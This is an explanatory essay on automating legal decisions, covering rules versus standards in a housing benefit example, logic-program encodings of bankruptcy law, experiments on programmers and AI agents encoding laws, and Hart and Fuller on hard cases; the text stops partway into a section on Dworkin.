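# Automating legal decisions with rules, and keeping a human for the hard cases

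## Legal decision points, rules and standards

Legal automation is the use of computers to do work that lawyers, officials or judges would otherwise do. Some of this work is clerical, such as searching documents or filling in forms. Some of it is deciding whether a person gets a benefit, owes a tax or has to pay a fine. Public bodies make a very large number of these decisions, and many look like procedures in which an official checks some conditions, applies a rule and announces the result. A computer could do the same more cheaply and without fatigue. Other decisions depend on how officials interpret words such as "reasonable" or "good cause", and two careful officials can read the same file and disagree.

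Most legal decisions mix rules and standards. It helps to break them into legal decision points, which are steps where an official or a system must settle one question before the legal process can continue. Housing benefit, which local councils in Britain pay towards the rent of people on low incomes, is a good example. Universal Credit, a newer benefit, has replaced it for most tenants of working age, but councils still pay it to many pensioners and to people in some kinds of temporary and supported housing.

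### One claim, five decision points

Suppose that Ms Hale, who is 41 and lives in temporary housing, applies to the council for the benefit on 20 May. She asks for payments from 1 April because she was too ill to apply sooner. She works part-time. A friend, Mr Dunn, shares the flat and pays half the bills, as he did at her two previous addresses. The council awards the benefit. In September she visits her sister in Canada for five weeks. The payments continue while she is away, and an official notices this in November. Most real claims are more complicated.

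| Decision point | Facts to find | Words to judge | Kind of norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she resident in the flat? | Travel dates, return ticket | "unlikely to exceed 4 weeks" | Mostly rule |
| Is her income below the limit? | Wages, savings | Few | Rule |
| Does she live with Mr Dunn as a couple? | Money, history, plans, feelings | "living together as a married couple" | Standard |
| Was the late claim excusable? | Dates of illness and of claim | "continuous good cause" | Standard, then rule |
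| Should the council recover the overpayment? | Whose mistake it was, what she knew, what she can afford | "reasonably have been expected to realise" | Standard, then discretion |

An official who works down this table does four kinds of work. She finds facts, such as when Ms Hale fell ill and whether the doctor's letter is genuine. She classifies those facts under legal terms, deciding for example whether the illness amounts to good cause. She applies rules by drawing the result that the law attaches to facts of that class. Finally, she exercises discretion, which is legal authority to choose among several lawful outcomes. A computer may do one of these well and another badly, so a claim that "the decision" can or cannot be automated usually needs to be split into claims about each kind of work before anyone can assess it.

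### Rules

A rule is a legal norm that fixes its conditions in advance, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, describes rules as attaching a determinate result to one or more triggering facts. A driver recorded at 61 has broken the limit, and nobody needs to judge whether that speed was dangerous in the circumstances.

The residence question contains a rule of this kind. A tenant who goes abroad keeps housing benefit for up to four weeks if she intends to return, has not let her home, and is unlikely to be away for more than four weeks. A program that simply paid for 28 days and then stopped would be wrong, as *Gateshead Council v Avery (HB)* (2026) shows. The case was decided by the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law from the tribunals below it. Mr Avery flew to Malaysia for a family wedding on 3 September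 2023 and came back on 5 October, on pre-booked flights. Because the trip was always going to last more than four weeks, he failed the third condition on the day he left and lost his entitlement for the whole absence, including the first 28 days. His case fell under the regulations for people of pension age, but if the same rule governs Ms Hale, she loses benefit for all five weeks of her trip to Canada.

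The income question is closer to pure arithmetic, even though the real calculation involves allowances and deductions as well as limits. But under the Social Security Contributions and Benefits Act 1992, a council counts the income and capital of a claimant's partner as her own. The official therefore cannot finish the calculation until she has decided whether Mr Dunn is Ms Hale's partner, which is the hardest question in the file.

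### Standards

A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", is a legal norm whose content officials and judges have to work out in each case. "Living together as a married couple" is a standard, and the Upper Tribunal's *PP v Basildon District Council (HB)* (2013) shows how much it can leave open. Mr P and Ms P bought a house together in 1999, sold it, and then rented together. The council decided they had lived as husband and wife since June 2005, counted their joint capital, and told Mr P to repay £23,105.25 in housing benefit. He said that they were friends, that his name had gone on the house only so that she could get a mortgage, and that they had shared rented homes since because of his health.

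The dispute was partly about facts. Mr P said that an elderly aunt had regularly given him large sums in cash, and the first judge did not believe him. But most of the facts were agreed, and the argument was over how to classify them. The first judge thought they showed the finances and trust of a married couple. On appeal, Judge Edward Jacobs accepted that another judge could have decided differently, but he dismissed the appeal. "In many cases, there is no right or wrong answer," he wrote. He relied on an earlier House of Lords ruling that a court which hears only points of law should leave such a classification alone unless it falls outside the bounds of reasonable judgment. The law therefore tolerates opposite answers on the same facts, and it would be odd to ask a programmer to reproduce that.

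Officials have had a checklist for decades. Its headings are a shared household, stability, financial support, a sexual relationship, children and public acknowledgement. Judge Jacobs thought these signposts useful but nearly always equivocal, because marriages vary so much on every one of them and an honest claimant can explain away almost any item. *Chapter 11* (2017) of the official guide for benefit decision makers notes that legislation does not define the phrase. It lists ten possible characteristics of a marriage, from mutual love to a shared surname, and warns that none is decisive and that each is significant only in the context of all the others. A simple points system therefore cannot work, because it gives a joint account the same weight in every file.

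The guide's example is Louise, who moves 75 miles to live in the specially adapted home of Andy, a wheelchair user she has known since childhood. She helps him dress and cooks his meals, and he pays her £100 a week. They share a household but are not a couple, because she came as his carer and they keep separate finances and social lives. If two or three of those details were different, the answer would be doubtful. *Chapter 11* (2026), from the current benefits handbook of the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), still has headings for much the same factors.

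### The same question in two forms

Whether a question falls under a rule or a standard is partly the lawmaker's choice, and the treatment of late claims shows the choice made both ways. Regulation 83 of *The Housing Benefit Regulations 2006* (2006), as it stood in October 2023, lets a claimant of working age reach back before the date of her claim if she had "continuous good cause" for not claiming earlier. Spelthorne Council's *Backdating Benefit* explains good cause as some fact that would probably have led "a reasonable person of his age and experience" to act as the claimant did. That is a standard. Once the official has applied it, a rule takes over. If *g* is the first day of continuous good cause, *c* the date of the claim and *r* the date on which the claimant asked for the earlier period, the council treats the claim as made on

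max(*g*, *c* − 1 month, *r* − 1 month),

that is, on the latest of the three dates. Ms Hale had good cause from 1 April at the latest, and she claimed and asked for backdating on the same day, 20 May. The formula gives 20 April, so she loses nineteen days however ill she was. If she recovered on 1 May and then simply let the matter slide, her good cause did not run up to the date of the claim and she gets no backdating at all.

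Claimants of pension age face no such inquiry. According to Shelter's *Backdated housing benefit claims*, a council can backdate their claims by up to three months without their having to ask. A computer could apply this rule without human help. But the rule sets the same three-month limit for a pensioner who forgot to claim as for one who spent six months in hospital.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of the two. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to settle their content beforehand, while standards cost more to apply each time. Rules also tend to cover some cases they should not and miss others they should. On this analysis, rules are worth their cost where similar cases recur often, as they do in a benefit system. Kaplow also separates the choice between rule and standard from the question of how complicated a law is, since even a forty-page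 provision can be a rule. This distinction matters for automation because computers handle length and complexity better than people do, but those are not what make "good cause" difficult.

### Discretion

Under regulation 100 of *The Housing Benefit Regulations 2006*, an overpayment is recoverable unless an official error caused it and the claimant could not reasonably have been expected to realise it was an overpayment. The council must therefore decide whether it overpaid Ms Hale, then whether the overpayment is recoverable and, if so, whether to recover it.

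Even tribunals get the order wrong. The council's letter to Mr Avery gave examples of changes he should report, such as a new job or a rent rise, but did not mention trips abroad. The lower tribunal reasoned that he could not have known to report his holiday and concluded that there had been no overpayment. The Upper Tribunal held that there plainly had been one. It then found that the misleading letter was an official error that had caused the overpayment, so the money was not recoverable. Mr Avery kept his money under both decisions, but the lower tribunal's reasoning was legally wrong, and an official or a program that followed it in the next case might well reach the wrong result.

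Suppose that Ms Hale's letter did mention trips abroad, so that the overpayment is recoverable. The council still does not have to recover it, according to the 2004 edition of the official overpayments guide, quoted on rightsnet, a forum for welfare advisers. The council may take the whole sum, deduct a little each week, or write the debt off. The current edition, *Part 4* (2024), tells councils to consider the person's health and finances, and to record their reasons when they choose whom to pursue. A claimant can appeal against the finding that money is legally recoverable from her, but she can challenge the decision to recover it only through judicial review, in which a court decides whether the council acted lawfully.

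An official who applies a standard such as "good cause" is supposed to reach the right classification, even if others might reasonably see it differently, whereas an official with discretion has several right answers available. She can still make a mistake by refusing to choose between them. The 2004 guide warned that a blanket policy of recovering every recoverable overpayment would be open to legal challenge. A council therefore should not use the simplest program for this decision point, which would always recover the overpayment. It is less clear whether a program that weighed income, illness and dependants would be open to the same objection.

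### What a general procedure has to do

A rule-based procedure is an explicit sequence of tests that gives the same output for the same inputs, whether a clerk with a flow chart or a computer runs it. The inputs themselves, however, may depend on human judgement. A program can contain the question "Is the claimant living with someone as a couple? Yes or no" and automate everything that follows from the answer, but an official still has to classify the claimant, and two officials may properly reach different answers.

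Procedures worth building must also generalise to cases their author did not have in mind. The Gateshead letter failed in a small way because its examples were written with money and households in mind, and a wedding in Malaysia did not fit them. The couple test has also had to deal with unforeseen cases. The definition that the tribunal applied to Mr P referred to a man and a woman, while the 2017 guide refers to two people, after Parliament had created civil partnerships and then opened marriage to same-sex couples. The guide also has to cover three unmarried people living in one relationship (officials treat all three as single). A procedure that gives the right answer in every case its author tested may be unable to handle the next case sensibly, but may produce an answer anyway.

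Engineers can also build a decision system that learns from data. They collect several thousand past files on couples, together with the decisions, and adjust the numbers inside a statistical model until its outputs match those decisions as closely as possible. They don't write a separate test for factors such as joint accounts. The model may pick up combinations of factors that no official could put into words, which is useful for a standard where no factor is decisive. However, nobody can point to the rule that produced a result. The model also reproduces errors in the old decisions, and it may not be reliable for a household unlike any in the files, even if it does well on familiar cases.

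### From expert systems to present use

The ambition to automate legal judgment is about as old as the computer industry. In 1958 the French jurist Lucien Mehl told a conference in England about a "consultation machine" that would answer questions across a wide field of law. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers built the first legal expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and apply them to a user's case. Most of these programs covered one narrow field. TAXMAN classified company reorganisations under American tax law. Another system worked out time limits for suing under the British Latent Damage Act 1986, and a group at Imperial College London encoded much of the British Nationality Act.

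Their successors are now common. Millions of Americans prepare their tax returns with TurboTax, which turns the tax code into a series of questions. Public authorities also use learned systems. Estonian inspectors use one on satellite images to check how farmers use subsidised hay fields, and some American courts consult statistical risk scores when deciding bail. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, are the newest candidates for legal work.

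Supporters argue that automation lowers the cost of legal help and removes the errors and biases of individual officials. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, accepts this for simple tasks such as issuing a fishing licence but rejects it as a general approach to law. He argues that most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code will fail, because code is meant to eliminate ambiguity and law needs some of the flexibility of ordinary language. He also argues that automation only moves responsibility from the official to the programmer, and that a responsible person must be able to explain each judgment in words. His argument about code is dated, because it came before language models that read and write ordinary prose, but his argument about responsibility does not depend on the technology. It applies to Ms Hale whether her refusal comes from a flow chart or a language model.

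Her claim leaves two questions open. How much of it can a procedure settle? And what should a person do with the rest?

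## Writing a law as a step-by-step procedure

Encoding a law means rewriting it in a language that a computer can run. The backdating formula for Ms Hale's claim was a very small encoding, and the Imperial College program for the British Nationality Act was a far larger one. Marek Sergot and five colleagues described the program in 1986 in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. A logic program is a list of statements of the form "this is true if those are true". The user enters some facts and a question, such as whether a certain child is a British citizen. The computer works backwards from the question through the statements until it reaches facts that settle the answer or runs out of statements to try.

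### A provision in four lines

Part of American bankruptcy law is short enough to show how this works. A person who goes through bankruptcy normally gets a discharge, a court order that frees her from her debts. Section 523(a) of the Bankruptcy Code lists debts that the discharge does not cover. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) used three of them in an experiment: debts from certain kinds of fraud and theft, family support such as child maintenance, and money that the debtor received for her education and has to repay. The discharge does cover educational debts if still owing them would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and her dependants.

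All of this fits into four lines, in which D stands for any one debt:

```
1  released(D)  IF  discharge_granted   UNLESS  survives(D)
2  survives(D)  IF  fraud_or_theft(D)
3  survives(D)  IF  family_support(D)
4  survives(D)  IF  education(D)        UNLESS  undue_hardship(D)
```

Line 1 is the general rule that a discharge releases debts. Lines 2 to 4 are the exceptions, and the end of line 4 is an exception to an exception. Lines 1 and 4 are defeasible rules, meaning their conclusions hold unless an exception applies.

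Suppose Ms Ortega has received a discharge. She has an unpaid hospital bill of $8,000 and a student loan of $30,000, and the judge has found no undue hardship. Line 1 releases the hospital bill because none of lines 2 to 4 applies to it. Line 4 applies to the loan and nothing overrides that line, so she still owes the $30,000.

Mr Lind also has a discharge and a student loan of $30,000, but he owes $6,000 in child support instead of a hospital bill, and the judge has found that repaying the loan would cause undue hardship. He still owes the child support under line 3. Line 4 does not apply to the loan because of the hardship finding, so line 1 releases it. The computer has to run the lines separately for each debt, because his child support has no bearing on his loan. Most of the people who encoded the provision for the experiment missed this.

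Somebody has to supply the program's inputs, as with the couple question in Ms Hale's claim. Here the inputs are the terms that never appear to the left of an IF. A clerk can read from the court file whether the judge granted a discharge, and loan papers usually show whether a debt was for education. But it may take a trial to establish whether a trustee's muddled accounts amount to fraud, and a judge has to decide whether there is undue hardship.

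Someone also has to decide how the program should treat missing information. In a typical logic program, an UNLESS clause has no effect until someone establishes that its condition is met, so if nobody enters anything about hardship, Mr Lind still owes his loan after bankruptcy. This default suits bankruptcy reasonably well, because most American courts require the debtor to prove hardship. It would suit other decisions badly, such as a benefit claim where the claimant left the box for illness empty, because the program would proceed as if someone had found her healthy.

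A programmer could try to replace the judge's answer with more lines. Most federal appeal courts use the Brunner test, named after a case, under which the debtor must show that she could not maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that she has made good-faith efforts to repay:

```
5  undue_hardship(D)  IF  no_minimal_living_standard(D)
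                      AND likely_to_persist(D)
                      AND good_faith_efforts(D)
```

The judge now answers three questions instead of one, and she still has to decide what "minimal" and "good faith" mean. Line 5 would also be wrong in the First and Eighth Circuits. Judges there weigh the debtor's resources, her necessary expenses and any other relevant circumstances, and nobody can list every relevant circumstance in advance. So the program needs the court as an input, and for some courts the judge has to go back to answering a single question.

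### Rules as code

In "rules as code" projects, a government writes and maintains a version of its rules that computers can run, alongside the ordinary text. In the more ambitious projects, drafters and programmers write both versions together, so that if they find a gap in the code, the drafters can revisit the wording before the law takes effect.

Some researchers have built programming languages for this work. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language for the French tax code. The designers of M++ wanted programs to follow the tax code clause by clause, rather than a structure the programmer might otherwise choose. They also wanted people to be able to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input.

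Code that follows the structure of the law is easier to check and change. If Congress abolished the hardship exception, a programmer would only need to delete the end of line 4. A lawyer who has never programmed could probably compare the four lines with the statute and notice if one were missing. Both tasks would be harder if the program scattered the same logic over a dozen screens of questions.

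*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) mentions several other designs in its review of earlier work. Catala, like M++, is a new programming language for legal rules. Logical English looks like ordinary English but restricts the grammar so that each sentence has only one translation into logic. PROLEG, which grew out of the logic language Prolog, separates exceptions from unproved facts because an exception often shifts the burden of proof to the other side in court.

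These languages help people express an interpretation clearly, but people still have to supply the interpretation. A proof of correctness checks the program against a specification, so a misreading of the statute in the specification won't make the proof fail.

### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested whether programmers who encoded the same law separately would produce programs that agree. They used a speed limit, which seems like one of the easiest laws to encode. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that Hartzog and Conti presented the results at Stanford that April in the paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

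*Strict-ish liability*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers without legal training each independently wrote a program to count speeding violations and issue mock tickets. They all had the speed limit and the car's speed, which a sensor had recorded over an hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

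This can happen even if nobody makes an arithmetic mistake. In a made-up example, the speed limit is 55 miles per hour, and a sensor that takes one reading a second records 54, 56, 57, 54, 58, 61, 56 and 54.

| What counts as one offence | Tickets | Tickets if the sensor takes ten readings a second |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading above 55 | 5 | About 50 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 55 | 2 | 2 |
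| Each trip with any speeding | 1 | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 65 | 0 | 0 |

All five programs apply a limit of 55 to the same drive. Under the first program, the size of the fine depends on how often the sensor takes a reading, which no legislature considered. An officer with a speed gun usually takes one reading and writes one ticket, so she never has to decide how many offences a driver commits in a minute. The question came up only when continuous measurement became possible.

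The programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin above the speed limit. In the experiment, the car exceeded the limit on hilly roads even with the cruise control set to the limit, so a program with no margin would fine a driver who was trying to comply. Police usually overlook a few miles per hour, and red-light cameras often have a grace period of a tenth or a fifth of a second. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), by the same four researchers, argues that legislators wrote many laws with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion", and that perfect enforcement would make those laws harsher than anyone intended. The paper proposes that an authority that automates one stage of enforcement, such as detection, should preserve human judgment and some inefficiency at another.

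Leniency that depends on who is watching can give two drivers different results for the same conduct. A published margin of five miles per hour would treat them alike, and a computer could apply it easily. The wide spread among the 52 programs shows that "55 miles per hour" is only part of the rule a machine would have to enforce, not that a speed limit can't be automated. If no one with authority fills in the rest first, each programmer will do it in her own way.

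### Fifteen versions of a bankruptcy provision

Lawyers might have noticed the missing parts. Escher and colleagues tested this possibility in 2021 with the bankruptcy provision above. They recruited 19 computer scientists, mostly students, and six law students in their second or third year. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs with each other, and six each worked with a law student. The 15 teams had internet access and up to five hours, including a warm-up exercise, to build a web page where a debtor could answer questions and find out whether the provision applied to her.

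The researchers then invented debtors with different combinations of debts and ran them through the finished tools. Only two of the 15 gave correct and complete advice about all three types of debt. One came from a team with a law student and the other from a pair of computer scientists.

Many of the 13 faulty tools failed for people with more than one debt. Some teams believed that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy, so their tools stopped asking questions once a user said that she owed child support. Mr Lind would have learned that he would still owe child support after bankruptcy, but not that he might escape his student loan. Other teams decided that bankruptcy cancels debts from fraud if the fraudster enrols in a course of study. One pair noticed that this "doesn't seem right" but concluded that the statute required it.

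The law students usually understood the provision. They spent a median of 31 minutes on legal research, compared with seven for the computer scientists, and none of them gave incorrect information when talking about the law directly. But they had trouble passing on what they understood. Most drew up an outline of questions for their partners to program, and many of these outlines did not say what should happen after a "yes", or what to do about a person with two kinds of debt. One flow chart ended when the user reported a debt from fraud. The programmers then treated the outline as final, even when the law student asked for a change. In half of these teams, the law student took no part in testing.

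In the successful mixed team, the law student read passages from court decisions aloud, asked how the code was organised, and eventually wrote the instructions as a series of "if" and "else if" statements. Their tool assembled its advice from a separate piece for each debt. The successful pair of computer scientists first misread the provision the same way other teams did, but one of them looked it up, found an explanation by a consumer law charity, and persuaded the other that they had misread it.

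None of the nine teams without a law student recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six copied the phrase into a question and left the debtor to interpret it. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns the burden on employers. One left hardship out, so its tool's answer to every student debtor was that her loan would survive bankruptcy.

Five of the six law students made the test stricter so that their partners could program it. Many replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have released debtors with incomes well above it. One tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities. Judges do not require that much deprivation, and some have said that a debtor may keep a pet or watch television. The sixth student refused to encode the "minimal" standard and had the tool refer student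 debtors to a lawyer.

Legal knowledge therefore led people to see the standard and then replace it with a harsher rule, because they assumed that a computer needed one. They were wrong even in 2021, since a program can always prompt a person for a finding, as line 4 does. The six teams that copied the phrase had in a sense kept the law intact, but they put the question to the debtor, the person least able to know how judges would answer it.

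Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists would have put their tool on a public website that gives legal advice, and 15 would have let court clerks use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students accepted the website, but none accepted use in court.

Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to large companies with long schedules and professional testing, such as the maker of TurboTax. The study's conditions were closer to those of a charity or a weekend programming contest. The numbers are also too small to show whether adding a lawyer reduces errors, since one success in six and one in nine are practically the same. The study shows fairly clearly that having a lawyer present doesn't guarantee success, and it identifies where the knowledge gets lost.

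### Determinate laws

Many people who write about legal automation recommend choosing laws that suit it. The legal scholar Harry Surden gave this advice a theoretical basis in his variable determinacy thesis, which, as Escher and colleagues summarise it, places laws on a spectrum. At one end are laws that leave officials so little room for choice that anyone who knows the law can predict the outcome. Programmers can model these laws as fixed sets of rules, and Surden gives personal income tax as an example. At the other end are open-ended standards, which computers are poorly suited to apply.

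The two experiments seem to count against this thesis. A speed limit is about as determinate as law gets, but 52 programmers encoded it in very different ways. The relation between the three types of debt is also determinate, since every court considers each debt separately, but 13 of 15 teams got it wrong. Escher and colleagues conclude that no one can tell beforehand whether a translation of a particular law will be accurate, and they doubt that there is a clear line between determinate and indeterminate law.

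The first part of this conclusion goes further than their evidence. Surden's thesis is about agreement among legal officials, but the experiments measured agreement among novices. A judge would have had no trouble with Mr Lind's two debts, and four lines of code handle them correctly. The failures show that even when a law is determinate, the people who write the program need to understand the law and check their work. They do not show that determinacy is useless as a guide. The two parts of the bankruptcy provision failed in different ways, as one would expect from the thesis. The teams that mishandled the debts missed an answer that already existed, but "undue hardship" had no agreed meaning for any team to look up.

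The speed limit is harder to fit with Surden's argument. Officials would agree that a driver at 61 had broken a limit of 55, but they might well disagree about how many offences she had committed over an hour, since few of them would ever have had to decide. A law can be determinate for the questions officials have dealt with but indeterminate for those a new machine raises. Anyone automating a law therefore has to ask how predictable the answers are to every question the program will face, including questions officials never had to answer.

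### Language models as drafters

People wrote the code in the two experiments, which took place before language models could do much of it. Nguyen and colleagues instead had AI agents (language models set up to carry out particular tasks) encode articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. One agent drafted, four others checked, and people then reviewed a selection of the results.

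For a given article, the drafting agent wrote a story of 200 to 300 words that ended in a yes-or-no legal question. It also wrote the article as a set of conditions and exceptions, and listed the relevant facts from the story. An ordinary program without AI applied the rules to the facts and returned true or false. The checking agents each gave a score from 0 to 100 for the realism of the story, the form of the rules, the logic and the law. If the average was below 70, the drafting agent received their comments and tried again.

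Because the scores are averaged, a draft with full marks for story, form and logic but zero for law would score 75 and pass. The researchers chose a pass mark of 70 as a practical compromise and expected human reviewers to catch the remaining errors.

Some drafts were good, such as the one for Article 20, which lets people take their data from one company to another. In one story, Sofia pays for a fitness app and asks for her data in a machine-readable form so that she can switch to a competitor. The company offers her only screenshots and PDF summaries. The draft had four conditions: she has asked for the data, the data are about her, the company holds them under a contract or with her consent, and it processes them automatically. Its one exception covered harm to the rights of others. The program correctly found that Sofia has the right. The draft also separated the existence of her right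 from the company's failure to respect it, two things that are easy to confuse.

In a similar story about a woman called Nina, the draft made verifying her identity a condition of the right. A company may reasonably check who is asking before it sends the data, but the check affects only when she gets the data, not whether she has the right. If nobody had verified her identity yet, the program would have concluded that she had no right.

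Another draft dealt with a German manufacturer that hired an outside health service to examine its machine operators. The manufacturer's personnel department then asked for details from the examinations, such as anxiety scores and medication. The GDPR has an exception that lets health professionals process medical data for occupational medicine. The draft treated the health service's and the personnel department's use of the data as one activity, so the exception covered both, and the program classified the arrangement as lawful. Every step followed logically from the rules as drafted, but the rules were wrong because they left out who was using the data.

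There were errors in the facts as well as the rules. One question was whether a company could change its sign-up page so that a box for advertising was already ticked, which the GDPR does not allow. The fact-finding agent listed facts about the existing page, where the box was empty. In another story, Anna bought an asthma inhaler online and left the box for marketing emails unticked, but the agent listed as a fact that these emails were necessary to perform her contract. The checking agents approved this list. Sometimes the fact-finding agent returned no facts, and the program gave the expected answer, "false", only because it had no facts to apply the rules to.

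In all of these examples except the empty lists of facts, the mistake worked against the person the law protects. The stricter hardship tests in the bankruptcy experiment also tended to work against debtors. Escher and colleagues suggest that researchers should study whether encoding systematically makes law harsher, and the GDPR examples give slightly more reason to suspect that it does. But Nguyen and colleagues chose those examples to illustrate types of failure, and the bankruptcy teams that would have forgiven fraudulent debts erred in the debtor's favour.

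Four hundred drafts passed four automatic checks, and reviewers chose 120 of them that seemed clear and unambiguous. Six annotators sorted these into good and bad cases, and a legal expert reviewed their decisions, but the paper does not report how many fell into each group, so it gives no error rate. Each annotator also had a separate set, so the study can't show how often they would have disagreed. The failures are still informative because they occurred in drafts that had already been screened for clarity, and messier cases would presumably have gone worse.

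Nguyen and colleagues found that the agents did best with articles that set out explicit conditions, like the right to move data, and badly with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and violations that involve failing to act. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes. A person will still have trouble spotting those that remain, because a wrong encoding can be tidy, consistent and easy to run.

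### Specifications and tests

Better specifications would have prevented much of the disagreement over the speed limit. A specification would say how often the sensor takes a reading, how far above the limit a car must go to commit an offence, and when one offence ends and the next begins. Given those definitions, competent programmers should produce nearly identical tickets. But the definitions also affect how many people pay fines, and how much, so they are legal choices that a legislature or transport authority ought to make and publish instead of leaving them to a contractor.

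Systematic testing would have caught most of the structural errors in the bankruptcy tools. A user may or may not have a debt from fraud and may or may not owe family support. She may also have no educational debt, an educational debt with undue hardship, or one without. This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible cases. A lawyer could write down the correct advice for all 12 before anyone writes code, and the programmer could then run the tool on each. Mr Lind's case is one of the 12, and a tool that stopped at his child support would fail on it. Escher and colleagues found the errors in much the same way, but they did not require the teams to write systematic tests. Every team did some testing, usually by trying a few inputs. When one tool failed, the programmer tried slightly different inputs, the error did not reappear, and the law student accepted that the problem had gone away.

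Public agencies have the same trouble on a larger scale. Escher and colleagues cite research finding that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to lower their bids. A system in Colorado asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appears nowhere in the rules. Test cases also don't help much if the people in charge have no interest in the results. Australia's Robodebt scheme charged welfare recipients for debts they did not owe, and later analyses blamed a rushed design, little testing and a political wish to be tough on welfare.

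The GDPR study suggests two easy improvements for language models. A draft could have to pass each of the four checks separately, so that a well-formed draft that gets the law wrong would still fail. Reviewers could also change one fact in a story, such as which company is using the data, and see whether the answer changes when it should. This would have exposed the error about the personnel department if someone had thought to change that fact.

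A test also needs a correct answer to compare the output with. The lawyer who fills in the table of 12 users can write "released" next to an educational debt with undue hardship because the table takes the hardship as given. Suppose she then adds a 50-year-old nurse who earns a little above the poverty line, looks after a sick parent and has repaid something in most years. Two good lawyers may disagree about whether the nurse's hardship is undue, and more careful programming cannot settle which answer to test for.

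## What makes a legal case hard

In a hard case, such as the nurse's bankruptcy, competent lawyers who agree on the facts can reasonably disagree about the legal result. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about why such cases arise and whether they have right answers. Much of the argument concerns an imaginary rule that forbids vehicles in a public park.

### No vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) used a rule banning vehicles from a park to answer the American legal realists, some of whom had claimed that rules do little to control judges' decisions. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning, where nobody doubts that it applies, and a "penumbra" of debatable cases that share some features with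 the standard case but lack others.

In a core case, an official can decide by deduction. Vehicles may not enter and a car is a vehicle, so the car may not enter. Deduction does not settle whether roller skates may enter, because the only disputed step is whether they are vehicles. An official can reason validly from either answer, keeping the skates out if they are vehicles and letting them in if they are not, and logic gives no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

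A programmer's natural response is to define "vehicle". Hart considered a judge who does this by picking three features of an ordinary car and treating them as necessary and sufficient in every context:

| Object | Normally used on land | Can carry a person | Can propel itself | Vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bicycle | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Aeroplane | No | Yes | Yes | No |
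| Child's electric car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electric wheelchair | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

His examples did not include the wheelchair. The definition excludes the child and the wheelchair user but allows a light aircraft to land on the grass. Anyone could write a better definition, but only by thinking about what the park is for, and that definition might also fail when the next unusual object appears.

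Three years later, Hart went further in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. He argued that all general rules have an open texture, meaning that how they apply to unforeseen cases is not settled in advance. He attributed this to two handicaps that lawmakers share. One is ignorance of fact, since nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances. The other is indeterminacy of aim. A council that bans vehicles has decided that quiet matters more than motorists' convenience, but if nobody on the council thought about children in toy electric cars, it has not decided whether quiet matters more than their pleasure. Closer study of the rule cannot settle that question, so someone has to decide it when the case first arises.

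Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, warns against using "open texture" as another word for vagueness. Friedrich Waismann, the philosopher who introduced the term, meant that even a precise word can become vague when something unexpected happens. The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined a bird that meets every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. More precise drafting reduces vagueness, but it cannot rule out every unexpected case.

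### The truck on the pedestal

Lon Fuller attacked the core, the part of this account that seemed safest. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) supposed that some residents want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, while others think it an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. A truck is as standard a vehicle as a car, yet it seems odd to say that the rule obviously forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that cars are an easy case only because the rule's purpose is so plain. A noisy car has to stay out whether the rule protects quiet or pedestrians' safety, so nobody needs to ask which.

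Fuller also imagined a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. A passenger whose train is late sits upright on a bench, snoring gently. Another man has brought a blanket and pillow to spend the night, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. A program that reliably detects sleep would fine the passenger and release the man with the blanket. Fuller asks whether a judge who did the opposite would be unfaithful to the law, and he clearly thinks not.

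Schauer prefers the station example because someone could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, whereas the passenger was certainly asleep. He also thinks that Fuller misunderstood why his own examples work. If the residents had wanted to plant poppies as their memorial, nobody would have cited the rule, because poppies are not vehicles. The truck is a puzzle only because the word "vehicle" covers it, whatever the rule's purpose. The language of a rule can therefore clearly apply to a case, as Hart said, even when the result is bad, as Fuller said.

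These examples show two ways a rule can run into trouble. Its words may give no clear answer, as with roller skates, or a clear answer that most people would reject, as with the sleeping passenger. The second problem is harder to notice when the decision is automated. A clerk who has to tell a program whether roller skates are vehicles will at least hesitate, and may ask someone. But a clerk who enters "asleep: yes" has no reason to hesitate, and the program fines the passenger without any sign that something has gone wrong.

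### Principles and right answers

Hart held that a judge has to choose how to decide a case in the penumbra, because the law does not settle it. Ronald Dworkin denied this, arguing that law contains principles as well as rules. A rule either applies or does not, while a principle can apply and still be outweighed by another.

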